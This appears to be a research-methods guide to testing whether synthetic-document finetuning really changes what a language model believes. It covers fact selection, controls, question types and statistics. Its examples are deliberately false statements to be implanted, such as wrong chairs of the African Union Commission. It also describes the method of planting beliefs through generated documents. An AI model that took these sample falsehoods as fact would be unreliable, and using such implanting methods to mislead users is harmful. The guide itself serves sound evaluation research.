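Suppose a team has a new knowledge-editing method that trains a model on synthetic documents. The team wants to know whether the method changes what the model believes or only the wording of its answers. It plans to use 40 facts, ten from each regime. Each fact will have a true twin and 50 questions about it.

### Forty facts and their twins

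An easy way to make the regimes comparable is to choose ten relations, such as chairing a commission or designing a building, and write one fact of each kind for every relation. The African Union examples make up one such set:

| Regime | Statement under test | True twin |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Ilva Torrund chaired the Quellmar Tidal Commission in 2020 | A real but little-known official chaired a real but little-known commission in 2020 |
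| Post-cutoff | Raila Odinga chaired the African Union Commission in April 2025 | Mahmoud Ali Youssouf chaired it in April 2025 |
| Obscure true | Amara Essy chaired it in 2002 | Alpha Oumar Konaré chaired it in 2005 |
| Counterfactual | Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma chaired it in 2020 | Moussa Faki Mahamat chaired it in 2020 |

Youssouf and Faki are the true answers to the same questions as Odinga and Dlamini-Zuma, so each pair can share one set of 50 questions. Torrund has no true version, so her twin has to be a real person the model can't identify. Essy's term is already true, and its twin is a similar fact that the model knows. These two twins need their own questions, which the team can write from the same templates.

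The team needs documents for 80 statements, including the twins. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of 40,000 documents on one fact at about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At those prices, the full set would cost about $6,400 with Haiku or $1,280 with Nano, excluding training.

### What the team can match

| Property | How to match it |
|---|---|
| Topic, relation and answer type | Use the same ten relations in every regime |
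| Name length | Choose names with the same number of tokens |
| Document style | Use one generator, one set of instructions and one mix of document types |
| Amount of training | Equalise the total number of tokens, not just the number of documents |
| Question difficulty | Use the same templates, then check how well the untouched model answers with the fact in its prompt |

Name length matters because some methods handle short names better. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, when the subject and object of each fact had as few tokens as possible. If invented names are longer than real ones, invented facts may look harder to implant for that reason alone.

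Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and belief hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, especially one that showed the model technical descriptions of the fact. Documents that stated the fact directly and never contradicted it worked better than vague ones, and this directness and consistency mattered more than realism. A language model may well write vaguer documents about an absurd claim than about a believable one, so the team should check how clearly a sample of documents from each regime states the fact.

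Matching the number of documents isn't enough to equalise training. Ten thousand documents of 2,000 tokens contain four times as much text as ten thousand of 500. When Slocum and colleagues compared their documents with passages of plain explanatory text, they generated extra passages because the passages were shorter, and the documents still worked better.

Some properties can't be the same in all four regimes, because a model can't have read about a newly invented person and a counterfactual fact always has a competing answer. Zhao and colleagues came close to matching real and invented subjects, but only by leaving out famous ones. The team can partly match prior plausibility by choosing facts from the range where the regimes overlap, but the post-cutoff falsehoods that a model rates as unlikely may not be typical of post-cutoff falsehoods in general. Pretraining exposure is even harder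 to adjust, so the team should measure it for every fact and include it in the analysis.

### An example of unmatched difficulty

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares public and fictional material without matched questions. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents in its prompt. They then sorted the tasks in a standard test by the origin of the document:

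| Documents | Tasks | Before training | After finetuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 836 | 9.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| Fictional or unclear | 1,063 | 17.5% | 31.1% | 32.9% |

Accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points on fictional documents and by 5.1 on public ones. The gain may be larger on the fictional documents because those tasks were easier, rather than because the training helps most with material the model has never read. The untrained model already did nearly twice as well on them, and the researchers accept that the public tasks may be harder. An answer also counted only if it met every item on a list of criteria, so a model could improve on a hard task without its accuracy rising.

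The training documents may also explain the result. A language model had made them by changing the names and numbers in public documents, so they may have resembled the fictional test documents more than the public ones. The evidence is also weaker than the number of tasks suggests. By the researchers' rough audit, the 1,063 fictional or unclear tasks came from only 187 documents, and the 836 public tasks came from 313. A fairer test would change the names and numbers in the public documents and ask equivalent questions about both versions.

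To filter the study's training questions, the researchers had a model answer each one with and without the document. They kept a question only if the answer met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed. The team in the worked design could apply the same rule to its 50 questions, replacing the document with the statement under test. This would remove questions that the model can't answer even when given the statement, which measure difficulty rather than belief.

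### Questions that separate belief from wording

The 50 questions should include several kinds. For the Dlamini-Zuma fact, the team could write ten of each of these:

- **Direct questions**, such as who chaired the Commission in 2020.
- **Two-option questions**, with Dlamini-Zuma and Faki as the options.
- **Consequences**, such as which country the chair in 2020 came from (South Africa or Chad).
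- **Practical tasks**, such as drafting a guest list for a 2020 meeting of heads of international organisations.
- **Challenges**, in which the user says that reference works name Faki.

If only the direct and two-option answers change, the method has probably changed the model's wording more than its belief. A single average would hide this. For example, the belief score in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages three tests, including a two-option question and an open question about the fact. The team should report results for each kind of question separately and decide beforehand which kinds will determine the conclusion.

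A model may score low on practical tasks because it doesn't accept the implanted fact, or because the tasks don't lead it to retrieve the fact. Researchers who use SDF to test how models behave have found that a model can recall an implanted fact when asked and still ignore it during a task. To distinguish the two explanations, the team can write a second version of each task that mentions the African Union Commission but not its chair. If the model then names Dlamini-Zuma, it had stored the fact but not retrieved it. If it names Faki, the old answer still overrides the implanted one.

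The true twin provides a realistic upper limit on how often an edited model will use the false fact. Suppose the unedited model, which knows about Faki, includes him in only 60% of the guest lists. An edited model that includes Dlamini-Zuma in 55% is then using the false fact almost as often as it would use a true one, although 55% looks low by itself.

Researchers can raise these scores by making the training documents resemble the tasks, or even by putting the test prompts at the start of the documents. This is useful for making a model act on a fact, but it spoils a test of belief because the model may learn how to respond to that sort of prompt. For this reason, the team should keep guest lists out of its documents.

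### The control conditions

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | The model already gave the answer |
| Model trained on unrelated text | Any training of this kind would have changed the answers |
| Model trained on the true twin | The topic and style of the documents caused the change, whether or not they were false |
| Untouched model with the fact in its prompt | The questions reward going along with a statement |

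#### Unrelated text

Ordinary web pages are too weak a control for training on synthetic documents. In the FictionalQA experiment, web text alone didn't improve answers about invented events, but documents about other invented events did. The control should therefore be unrelated text from the same generator as the main documents.

The team already has such models. If it edits one fact at a time, a model trained on one fact can serve as the control for another. For example, the model trained on Torrund can be the control for a fact about a building. The two facts only need to come from different sets of four, because facts in the same set overlap in subject.

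Sutradhar and Roger could compare 25 SDF models in this way. In their Jacobian lens test, the average count of words such as "wrong" just after a false statement was 0.534 in the original model, 0.324 in models trained on a different false fact, and 0.006 in models trained to believe that statement. So about 40% of the fall from 0.534 to 0.006 would have occurred without training on that statement. Without this control, a researcher would have counted the whole fall as evidence of belief.

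#### The true twin

Models trained on true twins could show whether that general fall requires false documents or happens with any synthetic documents. The team can also use them to check for side effects, such as worse instruction-following.

#### The fact in the prompt

The prompt control tests the questions as well as providing a baseline for the editing method. A model doesn't acquire a lasting belief from one sentence in its prompt, so if the prompted model scores as well as the edited one, the questions can't distinguish belief from compliance. In the honey experiment on the Alignment Forum, a model given a plain statement in the prompt did poorly on most of the four kinds of question. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with absurd claims made the prompted model outperform the finetuned one on all four, and instructing the model to pretend produced a score of 100%.

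Comparing an editing method with a weak prompt makes the method look better than it is. Slocum and colleagues found that pasting the background description into the prompt did worse on every test than the best of their 20 persuasive prompts. The team should put at least as much effort into its own prompts, include an instruction to pretend, and rely mainly on the questions where these prompts fail.

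Methods that work through the prompt also need a control that tests the trained model with the fact left out of the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger tried training only on documents, without ordinary conversations. At its best setting, this version scored 0.57 for belief with the fact in the tag. But it scored between 0.56 and 0.77, depending on the learning rate, for asserting the false facts with no tag. They added ordinary conversations to the training data to prevent the model from asserting the facts without the tag.

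### Correcting for the starting point

Suppose the post-cutoff facts go from a belief rate of 0.60 to 0.90 and the counterfactual facts from 0.05 to 0.85. Judged by the final rates, the method works slightly better on post-cutoff facts. Every measure that takes the starting point into account gives the opposite result:

| | Post-cutoff | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.60 | 0.05 |
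| After editing | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Change | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Share of the possible increase | 75% | 84% |
| Factor by which the odds rose | 6 | 108 |

The odds of an answer are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. A rate of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and a rate of 0.90 means odds of 9, which is six times as high.

The measures don't always agree. A rise from 0.05 to 0.24 also multiplies the odds by six, yet it's only 19 percentage points. The factor is also unstable when the untouched rate is near zero. If that rate were 0.02 instead of 0.05 for the counterfactual facts, the factor would be 278, and at 0.08 it would be 65. The team should choose its main measure before seeing the results and publish both rates.

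The analysis should also subtract the effect of training on unrelated facts. Suppose models trained on the target facts score 0.90 on the post-cutoff questions and 0.85 on the counterfactual ones. Models trained on other facts score 0.70 on the post-cutoff questions, perhaps because training made them less likely to decline, and 0.10 on the counterfactual ones. The effect of training on the fact itself is then 0.20 for post-cutoff facts and 0.75 for counterfactual facts.

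The baseline must use the same scoring rule as the final result. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original model went along with the false statement in its prompt 30% of the time, and 8% of the time it did so without citing the prompt. After training with 500 documents per fact, these rates were 57% and 32%. The increases are similar in percentage points (27 and 24), but the first rate almost doubled and the second quadrupled. They also calculated their main rates over all questions, including those with unclear answers, so every model had the same denominator.

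### Why the facts are the sample

Each regime will produce 500 answers, but they won't be independent. If a model accepts that Dlamini-Zuma chaired the Commission in 2020, it will probably answer most of the 50 questions about her accordingly. Treating such answers as independent is an error biologists call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, warns against it.

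The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between facts and not between questions about the same fact. With *m* questions per fact, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by this figure gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6, and the 500 answers are worth about 24. Other designs with the same correlation compare as follows:

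| Facts | Questions per fact | Total answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 20.6 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 40.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.6 | 192 |

Doubling the number of questions about the same ten facts adds almost no information. At this correlation, ten facts can never provide more information than 25 independent answers, however many questions the team writes. The team still needs several kinds of question to distinguish belief from the effects of wording, but it should spend any extra money on adding facts.

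If half of the 500 answers fit the false version, a calculation that treats them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points. With 24 answers, the same calculation gives ±20. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows that accurate intervals for grouped data also need fewer degrees of freedom. Ten facts give nine degrees of freedom, which widens the ±20 interval to ±23.

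A correlation of 0.4 isn't extreme. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance, generated from about 116 rules. The correlation within rules averages 0.896, so the questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. Comparing the two best models gave *p* = 0.15 with the questions treated as independent and *p* = 0.51 with the rules treated as the sample. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

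Asking the same question repeatedly helps even less than writing new ones. It reduces the randomness in a model's answer to that question, but not the variation between questions (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For two-option questions, the team can remove this randomness by reading the model's probability for each answer. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because this changes the behavior under study.

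#### How large an effect ten facts can show

The simplest sound analysis reduces each fact to one number, its average change in belief rate on the same questions before and after editing. The team then has ten numbers per regime and doesn't need to estimate ρ. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds such estimates uncertain even with 14 groups.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true effect that a design of this kind would detect 80% of the time:

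(*t*₀.₉₇₅ + *t*₀.₈₀) × *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of facts, *s* is the standard deviation of their changes, and the *t* values come from the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. If *s* is 0.25, we can detect an average change of about 0.25 with ten facts and 0.11 with all 40, which is enough to show whether the method works at all.

Comparing regimes is much harder. With ten facts in each regime, a difference between two regimes would have to be about 0.33 to be detected, and detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 45 facts in each. With five facts in each group, as in three of Slocum and colleagues' four categories, the difference would have to be about 0.5. Their contrast between egregious facts and the rest is often large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences between the other categories may well be due to chance.

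### A statistical model with exposure and plausibility

One number per fact discards information about individual questions. A mixed-effects model keeps it, and can also estimate how much exposure and plausibility matter. It has fixed effects, which are the influences the team wants to measure, and random effects, which allow individual facts and questions to differ from the average. In the statistical language R, the team could write:

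`glmer(fits ~ edited * (regime + exposure + plausibility) + (1 + edited | fact) + (1 | fact:question), family = binomial)`

The outcome, `fits`, is 1 if an answer fits the statement under test and 0 if it doesn't, so the statistical model predicts log-odds. The variable `edited` records whether the answer came from the edited language model. Its interaction with plausibility, for example, estimates how much more the edit changes belief in plausible facts than in implausible ones.

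The term `(1 + edited | fact)` gives each fact its own starting level and its own response to editing. Leaving out the varying response would treat 50 questions about one fact as 50 separate trials of the method, which is pseudoreplication again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such a term when the condition varies within an item, unless the statistical model then fails to converge.

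The last random effect, `(1 | fact:question)`, accounts for both models answering the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions, at first without the equivalent term. Adding the term lowered the standard error of the differences from 0.0157 to 0.0130.

Four regimes make six pairs, and testing them all without correction makes a false positive more likely. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, at least one of the six comparisons came out significant 19% of the time instead of 5%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%.

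The team should take its plausibility scores from questions it doesn't use to measure the outcome. Slocum and colleagues used the same two-option questions for their plausibility scores and for a test of belief, so some of the agreement between the scores and the results of that test could come from the shared wording.

The effect of exposure is harder to separate from the effect of the regime, because every invented fact has an exposure of zero and most counterfactual facts have a high one. The team can reduce this problem by choosing counterfactual facts about both famous and little-known subjects. It can also include both name counts and pair counts in the statistical model, since a post-cutoff fact may have a high name count but a pair count of zero. If the differences between regimes shrink once the statistical model includes plausibility and exposure, the regime labels were probably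 proxies for those two variables.

Forty facts are few for a model with so many terms. Clustering makes the uncertainty look too small unless the analysis corrects for it, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for one common correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard confidence intervals also fail for small sets of clustered questions, and that a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters did better. The team could fit a Bayesian version of its model and check whether the simple analysis with one number per fact finds an effect in the same direction.

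### A checklist for judging a published study

1. **Facts.** Did the researchers publish every fact, its true version and its date? Did they settle the list before seeing the results?
2. **Model.** Does each fact belong to the claimed regime for every model tested? An event can be post-cutoff for one model and familiar to another.
3. **Starting point.** Is there a score for the untouched model on each fact, with the same questions and scoring rule?
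4. **Matching.** Do the groups share relations, answer types, document style and number of training tokens? If not, could the difference explain the result?
5. **Prompt control.** How well does a strong prompt do on the same questions, including an instruction to pretend?
6. **Training controls.** Did the researchers train models on unrelated synthetic documents and on true ones?
7. **Use.** Does the effect appear in tasks that the training documents don't resemble, and does it survive a challenge?
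8. **Missing answers.** How many answers did the researchers exclude as refusals or as unclear, and was the number similar in every condition?
9. **Sample size.** How many facts are in each group, and do the error bars reflect variation between facts? An interval based on thousands of answers about five facts is almost certainly too narrow.
10. **Single facts.** Would the conclusion survive without the most extreme fact? In a group of five, one fact can move the average by up to 20 percentage points.
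11. **Scope.** Does the conclusion cover only the kinds of fact tested? Success with plausible news events says little about claims that contradict basic physics.
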